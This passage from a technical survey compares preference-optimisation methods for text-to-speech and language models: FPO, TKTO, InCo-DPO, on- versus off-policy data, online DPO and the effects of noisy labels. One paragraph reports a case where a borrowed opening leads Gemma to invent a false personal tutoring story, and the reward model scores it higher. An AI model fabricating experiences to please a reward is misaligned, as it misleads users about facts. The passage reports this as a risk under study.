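In speech, the two responses in a pair already share the same text and reference voice, but a fault may affect only a fraction of a second. In a ten-second utterance of 250 tokens, a mispronounced word lasting 0.4 seconds takes up only ten tokens. Utterance-level DPO penalises all 250 tokens of the rejected utterance, even though 96% of them are correct. The unwarranted penalties may average out over many pairs, since correct tokens also appear in chosen utterances, but in a small dataset they add noise.

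*Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) restricts training to the faulty parts of utterances. Its method, FPO, generates several versions of each utterance with different sampling settings. An automatic score combines intelligibility, predicted quality, speaker similarity and the difference in duration from a human recording. The highest-scoring version becomes the chosen utterance and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected utterance, provided their scores differ by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

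The next step is to mark where the faults are. Yao and colleagues distinguish errors that stay local from errors that spoil what follows:

| Fault | How they find it | What they mark |
|---|---|---|
| Mispronunciation | Speech recogniser with word timings | The faulty segment |
| Abnormal silence | Voice activity detector | The faulty segment |
| Unnatural pause | A language model's suggested pauses, then professional annotators | The faulty segment |
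| Repetition or missing text | Alignment of the recogniser's transcript with the target text | Everything from the start of the fault |

If a word starts repeating six seconds into the ten-second utterance, FPO marks the last 100 tokens. The model still processes the whole utterance, because later tokens depend on earlier ones, but the loss counts only the marked tokens. The published formula doesn't quite match this description, because it multiplies the loss by an indicator for marked tokens but leaves whole-utterance log-ratios inside the sigmoid. That would only give more weight to utterances with longer faults. Presumably the implementation uses log-ratios for individual tokens.

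Yao and colleagues compared FPO with utterance-level DPO on CosyVoice. They counted an utterance as a bad case if its predicted quality (UTMOS) was below 3 or its error rate was above 20%. The table gives results for Mandarin, then English.

| Method | Training utterances | CER and WER (%) | Bad cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 8.26, 6.97 | 31, 24 |
| Utterance-level DPO | 1,000 | 7.76, 6.54 | 17, 13 |
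| Utterance-level DPO | 2,000 | 6.06, 5.79 | 14, 12 |
| Utterance-level DPO | 5,000 | 4.14, 3.85 | 9, 8 |
| FPO | 1,000 | 3.92, 3.15 | 8, 5 |
| FPO | 2,000 | 3.79, 2.84 | 5, 4 |
| FPO | 5,000 | 3.11, 2.56 | 3, 2 |

FPO did slightly better with 1,000 utterances than utterance-level DPO did with 5,000. With 5,000 utterances, FPO's error rates approached those of human recordings (3.06% and 2.17%). Listeners preferred FPO to utterance-level DPO in 44.2% of comparisons, preferred DPO in 28.7% and heard no clear difference in the rest.

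FPO was less effective for properties of the whole utterance. Speaker similarity hardly changed from its starting values of 0.65 and 0.68, while utterance-level DPO raised it to 0.68 and 0.70. UTMOS was also slightly higher with DPO. This may be because a loss that counts only faulty segments does little to improve the voice as a whole. FPO needs less data, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that marking the faults in an utterance takes much more work than labelling it as better or worse.

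### Targeting tokens without pairs

*Data-efficient Targeted Token-level Preference Optimization for LLM-based Text-to-Speech* (Kotoge and Sasaki, 2025) presents a method that finds the important tokens automatically and doesn't need preference pairs. Kotoge and Sasaki studied the Japanese word 辛い, which speakers read as *karai* when it means "spicy" and *tsurai* when it means "hard". A speech model often gives every sample of a sentence the same reading, right or wrong, so the samples provide no contrast for DPO.

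Their method, TKTO, builds on Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a loss that labels individual responses as desirable or undesirable. It has two steps. The first trains two copies of the speech model with KTO, one (π⁺) on the correct labels and the other (π⁻) on the reversed labels. Where the two disagree about a token, that token probably matters for the label. With d_t for the token's log-probability under π⁺ minus its log-probability under π⁻, the token's weight is

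$$w_t=\exp\big(\mu\cdot\mathrm{clamp}(d_t,\,-2,\,2)\big),$$

with μ = 1 for desirable utterances and −1 for undesirable ones. (This μ is a setting, not a mean.) The clamp limits d_t to between −2 and 2, so weights range from 0.14 to 7.4.

The second step trains the actual policy. With r_t for a token's log-ratio against the reference model and z_t for a baseline that measures how far the policy has moved at that position, the loss is

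$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{TKTO}}=-\sum_t w_t\,v_t,\qquad v_t=\begin{cases}\sigma(\beta(r_t-z_t)) & \text{if desirable}\\ \sigma(\beta(z_t-r_t)) & \text{if undesirable.}\end{cases}$$

Training thus makes desirable tokens more probable and undesirable ones less probable, with the strongest effect on tokens with high weights. In undesirable utterances, the log-ratio between the two copies averaged −1.54 for tokens for the ambiguous character, which corresponds to a weight of 4.7. The average over all tokens was 0.12, which corresponds to a weight of 1.1 in a desirable utterance.

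Kotoge and Sasaki had GPT-5 write 5,000 sentences containing the word, half for each reading. They started from a version of CosyVoice 2 that they had fine-tuned on Japanese. They generated five samples of each sentence in each of two voices, then looked for a correct reading with a low CER and an incorrect one with a high CER. This produced only 1,500 pairs for DPO, but 9,000 single utterances for training without pairs. The table gives the results for the female voice, then the male one. A bad case is an utterance with a CER above 30%.

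| Method and data | Correct reading (%) | CER (%) | Bad cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.3, 66.8 | 12.8, 13.8 | 9.0, 9.5 |
| DPO, pairs | 70.6, 69.3 | 12.0, 13.0 | 7.6, 8.2 |
| KTO, pairs | 65.4, 65.1 | 6.6, 7.4 | 2.8, 3.0 |
| TKTO, pairs | 68.1, 70.1 | 5.9, 6.6 | 2.5, 2.9 |
| KTO, single utterances | 93.3, 95.2 | 7.9, 8.7 | 3.0, 3.2 |
| TKTO, single utterances | 94.9, 95.8 | 7.5, 8.5 | 2.9, 2.7 |

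TKTO did far better than DPO, but most of the improvement in reading accuracy came from the additional data. Switching KTO from pairs to single utterances raised accuracy by about 28 points for the female voice, and token weights added only another 1.6. The fall in CER came mostly from replacing DPO with KTO, since it already appeared when KTO used pairs. Accuracy and CER can change independently because both readings are spelled the same, so a recogniser may write the correct characters for the wrong pronunciation.

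The paper's summary claims a 39% improvement in accuracy and a 54% reduction in CER, but these figures match two versions of the model, one trained on single utterances and the other on pairs. The version with the high accuracy reduced CER by 41% for the female voice. The experiments cover only one ambiguous word and one base model, and only one listener rated the naturalness of the speech.

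## Should the responses come from the model being trained?

Xiao and colleagues sampled both responses in each pair from the model they were training, whereas Geng and colleagues took both from other models. Both approaches improved the model being trained. On-policy responses contain that model's typical strengths and mistakes, but they are rarely much better than its usual output. Off-policy responses can come from a far better model, but the model being trained might hardly ever write anything like them.

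Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) argued for using responses sampled from the model being trained, known as on-policy data, in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) describe that paper's experiments and theory as generally favouring on-policy methods. In their own experiments, on-policy data worked better for a well-trained chat model, but weaker models improved more with responses from other sources.

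### Responses the model would hardly ever write

Training on responses that the policy would hardly ever write can lower the DPO loss a long way while barely changing the policy's own answers. For example, at some point in an answer, the policy might give the next word "The" a probability of 0.6, "Sure" 0.399 and "Historically" 0.001. If training on an answer from another source makes "Historically" ten times as probable, the chosen response's log-ratio rises by 2.3, but the policy will still use the word there in only one answer in a hundred. Raising "The" from 0.6 to 0.8 would change one answer in five, but would add only 0.29 to the log-ratio.

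DPO also adjusts the probability of each token given the text before it. If a preferred response from another source opens with a table, most of its tokens train the policy to continue a table that it would rarely have started. This is exposure bias, a mismatch between the text a model trains on and the text it generates. Rejected responses from other sources have a similar problem, since a policy that never misspells words gains little from pairs that penalise misspelling.

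Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, measure how typical a response is of the policy with a consistency weight, which they take from an earlier method called WPO:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\Big).$$

The sum over all tokens v in the vocabulary is the average probability of a token that the policy samples at that position. In the example above it is 0.52, so "The" has a ratio of 1.16 and "Historically" a ratio of 0.002. The weight is the geometric mean of these ratios over the whole response. Gemma-2-9B-it's own responses had an average weight of 0.91, compared with 0.54 for responses from the larger model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

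A low weight doesn't make a response useless, because training on an untypical answer can still change typical ones as a side effect.

### Responses the model can't sample

If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts, five samples have a 0.5% chance of including a correct solution, so almost every pair will contrast two wrong ones. At a success rate of one in ten, the chance rises to 41%. On-policy data therefore works best for abilities that the model already shows some of the time. Kim and colleagues' analysis also implies that a rare good response gets only a weak push, because the push on a response is proportional to how often it appears in the pairs.

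Wang and colleagues found a case where this limit mattered more than the mismatch. They trained a version of Mistral-7B that had been through SFT but little other training. Each of their two datasets paired the best and worst of five responses, written by Mistral itself in one and by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in the other. Qwen's responses scored much higher on the reward model ArmoRM, and training on them gave a clearly higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

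Models with more extensive post-training instead did better with their own responses. Gemma-2-9B-it reached a win rate of 68.4% with its own responses and 65.8% with Qwen's. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct the figures were 48.1% and 46.9%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Wang and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between the responses and the model does less harm when the model has had little post-training. But such a model also has more to gain from better responses, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

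### The best source can change during training

Sun and colleagues tested both sources over two rounds of DPO. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, where several models had written the responses. For the on-policy pairs, the current policy answered every UltraFeedback prompt twice. A small preference model, PairRM, labelled both datasets, so a difference in labellers can't explain the results.

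They started from three models. Meta had already trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on human preferences, while Zephyr-7B (a version of Mistral-7B) and the smaller Phi-2 had only been through SFT. The table gives length-corrected win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.

| Data in round one, then round two | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
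| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy, off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy, on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round of training, on-policy pairs improved Llama three times as much as off-policy pairs did, but they improved Zephyr less than half as much. After a round of off-policy training, however, on-policy pairs raised Zephyr's score by 12.5 points. Zephyr reached 33.3% when it trained on off-policy pairs first and on-policy pairs second, compared with 22.2% in the reverse order.

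Phi-2's win rates have standard errors of up to about 0.8 points, so any single difference between them is weak evidence. But off-policy pairs did better in all nine comparisons across Phi-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B.

Sun and colleagues explain the results by dividing training into two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model has learned little about what people prefer and benefits from diverse responses. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it benefits more from high-quality responses close to the ones it should give.

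Both off-policy rounds used the same UltraFeedback pairs, whereas each on-policy round used new ones, which weakens the evidence for a change of stage. Llama's gain of 0.1 points and Zephyr's gain of 3.0 in a second off-policy round might mean only that models learn little from a second pass over the same pairs. This problem doesn't affect the first-round results, which show that the best source of responses depends on the starting model.

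### Is diversity the reason?

To separate diversity from which model wrote the responses, Sun and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to every prompt and trained Zephyr on the pairs. These pairs are off-policy for Zephyr, but both answers come from one model, as in on-policy data. The Llama answers were also high quality, with a judge model preferring a random one to UltraFeedback's chosen response in 58.8% of comparisons after correcting for length.

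| Data | Gain from untrained Zephyr | Gain after a round on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Pairs written by Llama | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Pairs written by Zephyr | 5.6 | 12.5 |

The first column helps check Pan and colleagues' claim that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. Llama's answers were better than UltraFeedback's, but UltraFeedback improved Zephyr more than twice as much as Llama's answers did.

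Whether diversity was the reason is less certain. Sun and colleagues measure it by the difference between the log-probabilities that a model gives to the chosen and rejected responses, which varied widely in UltraFeedback and stayed close to zero in the Llama pairs. But this measures how differently a model rates two responses, not how varied a dataset is. UltraFeedback's pairs probably also had a wider quality gap, because they came from models of very different ability, while each Llama pair consisted of two samples from the same model. A combination of more response authors and wider quality gaps could explain the result equally well. Curci and colleagues found that most models gained more from nine response authors than from two, which is consistent with the number of authors playing a part.

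The second column also fits the simpler explanation that new pairs help more than old ones. But Zephyr's own pairs helped more than Llama's, although both sets were new, so by then on-policy sampling seems to have had some advantage beyond the newness of the pairs.

### Predicting which source will help

Sun and colleagues propose a test that needs no training run. For each prompt, a preference model compares each of two on-policy responses with each of two off-policy responses, giving four comparisons. They recommend training on on-policy pairs if the on-policy responses win more than half of the comparisons across all prompts, and on off-policy pairs otherwise. With 2,000 prompts, the test takes about 3.2% as much compute as one pass of DPO over the full dataset.

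Sun and colleagues derive the test from an ideal policy in which the log-probability of a response equals its reward plus a constant. The closer a model is to this ideal, the more often it should assign the higher probability to the response that the preference model scores higher. They then assume that the policy always assigns higher probability to its own responses than to outside ones. If so, the two models rank a pair the same way exactly when the preference model scores the policy's own response higher, so their rate of agreement equals the policy's win rate.

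| Starting model | Share of wins for on-policy responses: at the start, after off-policy DPO, after on-policy DPO |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.62, 0.66, 0.69 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.40, 0.66, 0.58 |
| Phi-2 | 0.23, 0.25, 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.35, 0.47, 0.38 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.22, 0.26, 0.24 |

(The published formula puts the off-policy wins in the numerator, but the reported scores match the algorithm only if they are shares of on-policy wins.)

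The test predicted the better source in 14 of 15 cases. It failed for Zephyr after a round of on-policy training. On-policy responses won 58% of the comparisons, but off-policy pairs gave the larger gain, 8.5 points against 5.5. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of the on-policy responses, which won only 46% of the time when GPT-4-turbo compared them with just the chosen responses in UltraFeedback. Comparing new responses with the old chosen ones, instead of with both members of each pair, might therefore be a better test, though one failure is weak evidence for the change.

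The test measures quality, not diversity, so it doesn't directly test the two-stage explanation. For untrained Zephyr, it would probably favour Llama's answers over UltraFeedback, which would be the wrong choice.

### Adding a small share of on-policy responses

Pan and colleagues tried a less drastic change on UltraFeedback, replacing a tenth or a fifth of the off-policy data with pairs whose rejected responses came from the model being trained, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They tested this with chosen responses from the best tier and, separately, from the low tier.

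| Chosen responses | Win rate (%) with no on-policy data | With 10% | With 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best tier | 34.5 | 39.4 | 39.2 |
| Low tier | 25.8 | 27.7 | 27.4 |

Mixing in 10% on-policy data raised the win rate by 4.9 points with the best chosen responses, but by only 1.9 points with low-tier ones. Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data amplifies the benefit of good chosen responses and can't compensate for poor ones. The 4.9-point gain depends partly on the baseline, which used low-tier rejected responses. Pairing the best responses with the worst gave a win rate of 36.5% without any on-policy data, and measured against that, the gain would be 2.9 points.

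Results on other benchmarks were mixed. With the best chosen responses, 10% on-policy data raised the mathematics score on GSM8K from 80.8 to 82.2 but lowered the TruthfulQA score from 58.6 to 56.7.

Raising the share of on-policy data from 10% to 20% changed almost nothing, and Pan and colleagues didn't test larger shares because earlier work had reported unstable training with them. In a separate experiment, the policy generated new rejected responses at every step, and the win rate was 37.6%, slightly below that of both mixtures. According to their theorem, the downward pushes from such responses largely cancel at the start of training, so a dataset may benefit from keeping some rejected responses that the policy didn't generate.

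### Borrowing only the opening

Wang and colleagues combine the two sources within a single response. Their method, InCo-DPO, works as follows:

1. A stronger model, usually Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, begins an answer to the prompt. The method keeps only the first two, four or eight tokens.
2. The model under training continues from this opening to the end of the answer. It samples at a temperature of 0.6 instead of the usual 0.8, which makes it choose its most probable tokens more often.
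3. After collecting five such answers, the reward model ArmoRM scores them all.
4. The answer with the highest score becomes the chosen response and the one with the lowest score becomes the rejected one. Ordinary DPO follows.

The method assumes that a good start leads to a good answer. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses, the reward for the first 100 tokens correlated at 0.81 with the reward for the whole response. This slightly overstates the relationship, because some responses were shorter than 100 tokens and so had two identical rewards.

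The next table compares response sources for Gemma-2-9B-it. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult prompts on which a judge model compares the tested model's answers with GPT-4's. For the rewritten answers, Gemma received Qwen's complete answer and wrote an improved version in its own words.

| Source of both responses | Average reward | Consistency weight | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
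| Before DPO | – | – | 47.9 | 41.1 |
| Qwen | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| Gemma | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen, rewritten by Gemma | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4 | 56.9 |
| Opening by Qwen, continued by Gemma | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 | 60.8 |

A few borrowed tokens closed most of the gap in reward between Gemma's answers and Qwen's, with almost no loss of consistency. But the consistency weight is an average over all tokens, so four unusual tokens in a long answer can hardly affect it. The lower temperature also helped to keep the weight high. At a temperature of 0.8, the weight was 0.86.

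As openings lengthened, the reward rose quickly up to ten tokens, more slowly up to 50, and then fell. Win rates were highest with openings of two to ten tokens.

InCo-DPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's AlpacaEval win rate from 48.1% with purely on-policy pairs to 50.6%, and its Arena-Hard win rate from 35.2% to 37.9%. These gains are small, and the comparison slightly favours InCo-DPO because Wang and colleagues searched for its best learning rate and opening length but used previously recommended settings for on-policy training. Still, borrowed openings improved Gemma's AlpacaEval win rate by 1.7 to 7.3 points, with gains on all three sets of prompts and with all three outside models tested. With one of those models, Athene-70B, the win rate was 57.2% when it wrote the whole response and 70.1% when it wrote just the opening.

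One of their examples shows a risk of borrowed openings. The prompt asks for an event in which the responder made a positive impact on someone's life. Without a borrowed opening, Gemma answers that a language model has no personal experiences. Given the opening "A few years ago", it invents a story about tutoring a girl in mathematics, and the reward rises from 0.08 to 0.23. The story follows the prompt better, but it is untrue. Borrowed openings can therefore cause a model to invent an answer when it was right to refuse, and a reward model that favours the invented answer will pass this behaviour on to the policy.

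The method requires only a model that can continue a sequence, so in principle it also works for speech tokens, with a stronger synthesiser generating the start of the sequence.

### When every outside response is chosen

Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler way to use answers from a stronger model. In every pair, they used the stronger model's complete answer as the chosen response and one of the policy's answers as the rejected response. They removed pairs in which the reward model scored the stronger model's answer lower. Training on this dataset worked less well than using purely on-policy pairs, although they give no figures.

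They suspect that the rule disrupts the distribution of preferences. For some prompts, the policy's own answers scored higher than the outside ones, and forcing them into the rejected role would add noise. But their filter had already removed the pairs in the wrong order, so the remaining labels matched the reward model's ranking. The filtered data still had no examples in which the policy's own answer was preferred.

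Another possible explanation, which Curci and colleagues proposed for their own failures, is that the policy learned to recognise which source each response came from. A dataset in which human recordings are always preferred to synthetic speech allows the same shortcut. InCo-DPO avoids the problem because the policy continues a borrowed opening in both responses of a pair, so the source no longer predicts the label.

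Answers from other models might also do less harm if they can be rejected as well as chosen. In the WPO experiments, one strong model's answer was scored alongside four on-policy ones, and the chosen and rejected answers were picked by reward. WPO also gives more weight to pairs that are typical of the policy. When Wang and colleagues tried this with Qwen's answers, Gemma reached 72.3% on AlpacaEval, but Llama reached only 36.1%. Llama did almost as badly when they used WPO with InCo-DPO's pairs, so the loss itself may have been unsuitable for Llama.

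### How often to collect new pairs

On-policy pairs don't stay on-policy for long, because training changes the model that generated them. Developers can deal with this in three ways, which differ in how often they collect new data.

Standard DPO is also called offline DPO because it uses a fixed dataset. If the model being trained generated the response pairs, they match its output distribution exactly only at the first update, because each update changes the model.

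In iterative DPO, the current model answers a set of prompts, a labeller turns the answers into preference pairs, and DPO trains the model on them. The improved model then answers the prompts for the next round. Sun and colleagues used two rounds in their on-policy runs, and Tian and colleagues used three for speech.

Online DPO shortens the cycle to a single training step. For each prompt, the policy generates two responses, a labeller ranks them, and the pair contributes to the next update. The responses always come from the current policy, but the policy must generate text throughout training and the labeller must keep up. In practice, the labeller is therefore a reward or judge model instead of a person, and the method reintroduces much of the complexity that DPO was meant to remove.

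Iterative DPO also requires a decision about the reference model. Sun and colleagues replaced it at the start of each round with the latest version of the policy. Under the ideal solution from the derivation of DPO, the first round gives a policy π₁ proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). If π₁ is the reference for a second round with the same reward, the result is

$$\pi_2(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_1(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{2r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

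Two rounds at β = 0.1 therefore have the same ideal solution as one round at β = 0.05, which lets the policy move further from the original model. Some of the benefit of a second round could come from this extra freedom rather than from fresher data. But repeating a round on the same off-policy pairs gives the policy the same freedom, and Llama gained almost nothing from the repeat.

Fresh responses can't make up for a weak starting model, at least over two rounds. Zephyr reached 19.2% after two on-policy rounds, less than the 20.8% it reached after a single off-policy one. Repeated rounds can also make a model worse. When Sun and colleagues replaced DPO with SLiC-HF, another loss for preference pairs, an off-policy round followed by an on-policy one reduced Llama's win rate to 12.7%, compared with 40.6% for the same sequence with DPO.

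### Online training in a speech-understanding model

*Voxtral* (Liu, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares offline and online DPO for two models by the French company Mistral AI, Voxtral Mini (4.7 billion parameters) and Voxtral Small (24.3 billion). Both take speech or text as input and respond in text, so the preference pairs contain written answers and the problems of generating sound don't arise.

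In the online version, the current policy generated two answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.5. A text-only reward model then ranked them based on the conversation, with a transcript in place of the audio. This let the developers reuse an existing reward model, but a transcript leaves out tone of voice and background sounds. The reward model therefore had no basis for scoring whether an answer took them into account.

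The developers tested the models on questions about recordings of up to 19 minutes. A judge model with access to a transcript and a reference answer decided whether each answer was helpful and graded it from 0 to 5. It judged every answer ten times, and the table gives the average and standard deviation over these repetitions. The last column gives the models' WER on short English recordings.

| Model | Helpful answers (%) | Grade | WER (%) |
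|---|---|---|---|
| Mini, SFT only | 83.5 ± 2.2 | 3.92 ± 0.04 | 6.77 |
| Mini, offline DPO | 84.9 ± 3.2 | 3.92 ± 0.08 | 6.78 |
| Mini, online DPO | 85.6 ± 3.8 | 4.08 ± 0.07 | 6.79 |
| Small, SFT only | 86.6 ± 1.0 | 4.16 ± 0.03 | 6.31 |
| Small, offline DPO | 87.3 ± 1.7 | 4.19 ± 0.04 | 6.32 |
| Small, online DPO | 88.3 ± 2.0 | 4.38 ± 0.06 | 6.50 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that online DPO was more effective than offline DPO. The grades support this because online DPO raised them by 0.16 and 0.19 over offline DPO, much more than the judge's inconsistency would explain. The differences in the share of helpful answers are too small to separate from that inconsistency. The standard deviations also don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs. Liu and colleagues describe the offline pairs only briefly, so the advantage might come partly from a different labeller or from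 differences in the responses other than freshness.

Online DPO improved the answers of the larger model, Voxtral Small, but slightly raised its transcription WER, from 6.31% to 6.50%. Mistral released the online DPO version of Voxtral Mini but kept the SFT version of Voxtral Small as the default.

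## Who or what should label the pairs, and what do wrong labels cost?

Voxtral's reward model had no access to the audio. Every other kind of labeller also has limits that carry over into the dataset. Builders of text datasets have five main kinds of labeller to choose from.

| Labeller | What the label records | Main cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | Which response a person prefers | Working time for every comparison | Disagreement, inattention, a liking for long or confident answers |
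| Judge model | Which response a general language model rates higher | At least one model call per response or pair | A liking for long answers, or for whichever answer comes first |
| Reward model | Which response scores higher with a network trained on earlier preferences | Training data once, then little per response | Wrong scores for unfamiliar kinds of response |
| Automatic check | Whether an answer matches a key or code passes its tests | Writing the key or the tests | Wrong reasoning that reaches the right answer; no information on style |
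| Assumed ranking of sources | Which model wrote the response | Nothing | Every prompt where the weaker model answered better |

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects published estimates of how often labels differ from a reference label, such as an expert's. On MT-Bench conversations, the disagreement rate was 19–37% for crowd workers and 15–34% for judge models. On summaries of Reddit posts, it was 22% for a judge model and 21–27% for reward models. On Meta's helpfulness and safety data, it was about 41% for a judge model and 36–37% for reward models. The task seems to matter at least as much as the kind of labeller. Experts also disagree with one another, so some of these differences aren't errors.

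Judge models need protection against position bias, the tendency to favour the answer in a particular slot of the prompt. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, has judge models compare every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. Four responses form six pairs, so this takes 12 calls per judge, whereas scoring each response separately takes four. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four responses per prompt, scoring each one separately with the open model gpt-oss-120b, and pairing a top-scoring response with up to two of the lowest-scoring ones. For safety prompts, which were scored from 1 to 5, the best response had to score above 3 and beat the rejected one by at least 1.

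Pairs can be labelled at no cost by assuming that one source gives better answers than another, but these labels can often be wrong. Suppose the quality of each model's answers is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the stronger model's average is higher by 1. If the answers vary independently, the stronger model gives the worse answer in 24% of pairs. Geng and colleagues nevertheless found that training on such labels can work as well as training on GPT-4o's rankings.

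### Comparisons of whole datasets

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran an early comparison of preference datasets in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, with DPO on 14 datasets and tested it on 11 benchmarks. The table shows some of the results. Its last column averages six categories of ability, including the two in the columns before it.

| Dataset | Labels | Pairs | Instruction following | Safety | Average |
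|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | – | 44.2 | 91.8 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Volunteer users | 34,269 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 51.5 |
| AlpacaFarm | Human annotators | 9,686 | 44.5 | 90.7 | 56.2 |
| AlpacaFarm | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 46.3 | 89.5 | 56.9 |
| StackExchange | Votes on web posts | 500,000 | 44.6 | 92.6 | 57.8 |
| HelpSteer | Human scores for separate aspects | 9,270 | 45.2 | 92.5 | 58.0 |
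| HH-RLHF | Human annotators | 158,530 | 45.4 | 93.1 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4, overall score | 60,908 | 51.1 | 92.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4, average over aspects | 60,908 | 52.8 | 91.9 | 61.0 |

Training on Chatbot Arena votes improved instruction following but cut the safety score by more than 30 points. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers generally preferred more toxic answers. If so, the labels may have accurately recorded what those users liked, and the safety score fell because of who labelled the pairs.

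"Unpacking DPO and PPO" trained models with both algorithms on five preference datasets, after cutting the larger ones to 60,908 pairs. Among the four datasets of equal size, the average score after DPO ranged from 56.7 to 61.0. PPO scored 0.1 to 1.2 points higher than DPO, depending on the dataset, and 0.7 points higher on average. Scores therefore varied several times as much with the dataset as with the algorithm. But the datasets also differed in their prompts and in who or what wrote the responses, so the 4.3-point range doesn't measure the effect of labels alone.

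*When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five newer or updated datasets on eight models and 14 benchmarks. TuluDPO, the dataset behind Tülu 3, was the best of the five for every model. It raised the average score of a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B from 50.1 to 54.0, while UltraFeedback raised it to 51.4 and HelpSteer to 50.4.

An independent reward model also scored every response. In four of the datasets, its rankings matched only 70–80% of the labels. Agreement was higher for the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, possibly because missing features and syntax errors are easy to recognise. Training on these code pairs raised Llama's score on the programming test HumanEval from 57.9 to 70.7, but its score on the science questions of ARC-Challenge fell from 55.0 to 45.1, so having labels that were easier to get right did not make up for the narrow choice of tasks.

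Djuhera and colleagues then built UltraMix from pairs in all five datasets whose labels the reward model confirmed. UltraMix is 30% smaller than TuluDPO but raised Llama's average to 56.0. It raised the average of a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B to 62.1, compared with 59.6 for TuluDPO. Cleaner labels probably account for only part of the improvement. A first version, filtered for label agreement and prompt quality, beat TuluDPO by 0.2 points on Llama and 0.9 on Qwen. Most of the gain came after the researchers added 20,000 pairs to strengthen mathematics, programming and instruction following.

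### Different labels for the same responses

A better test of labellers would keep the responses fixed and change only the labels. The two UltraFeedback rows in Ivison and colleagues' table come close to this. Ranking responses by the average of GPT-4's scores for separate aspects gave a model that scored 0.7 points higher than ranking them by GPT-4's overall score. Averaging should reduce random errors, but a difference this small could easily be chance. HelpSteer, which also scores aspects separately, matched HH-RLHF with about a seventeenth of the pairs.

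Ivison and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preferences matters more than the quality of the responses, while Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response matters most. These findings may be compatible, because a more accurate labeller picks better responses as chosen, so improving the labels usually improves the chosen responses too.

Pan and colleagues compared a reward model with a judge model on the UltraFeedback part of the Tülu 3 data. The two models ranked the responses to 10,000 prompts differently, and DPO worked better on the data selected by the reward model. Their comparison didn't include human labels. Ivison and colleagues' AlpacaFarm results compare human labels with GPT-4 labels, but the GPT-4 set was twice as large. None of these experiments trains the same model on human, judge-model and reward-model labels for one fixed set of pairs, so they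 can't establish which kind of labeller is best.

A labeller that scores higher on agreement tests doesn't always produce a better policy. In Ivison and colleagues' PPO experiments, training a 13-billion-parameter reward model on more varied data raised its score on RewardBench, which tests agreement with known preferences, from 61.0 to 79.8. The policy trained with this reward model averaged 61.6, compared with 62.2 for the one trained with the original.

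### What a flipped label does to training

If response A is better than B but the label says the opposite, DPO raises the probability of B and lowers that of A. This gets worse as training progresses because DPO weights each pair's gradient by σ(−m), where m is the policy's margin in favour of the response labelled as better. If the policy has learned to favour A by a margin of 2, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.12. A flipped pair has a margin of −2 and a weight of 0.88, about seven times as large.

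Correctly labelled pairs can outweigh similar pairs whose labels are flipped. At the start of training, every pair has a weight of 0.5, so flipping 20% of the labels reduces the net push to 60% of what clean data would give, and flipping 40% reduces it to 20%. As the margin grows, the flipped pairs gain weight. With 20% flipped, the two groups cancel out at a margin of log 4, or about 1.39, so the policy still prefers the better response, but by less than it would with clean labels. This calculation treats the pairs as equivalent. A large model can also memorise individual pairs, including wrongly labelled ones, and the correct labels on similar pairs then no longer offset the errors.

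Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove an error bound for a loss that corrects for random flips. With n pairs and a flip rate of ε, the bound is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)\sqrt n}.$$

Keeping it constant therefore takes 2.8 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. The proof assumes a simplified policy and a known flip rate, so these factors are a guide to how the number of pairs needed grows with the flip rate rather than a prediction for real models.

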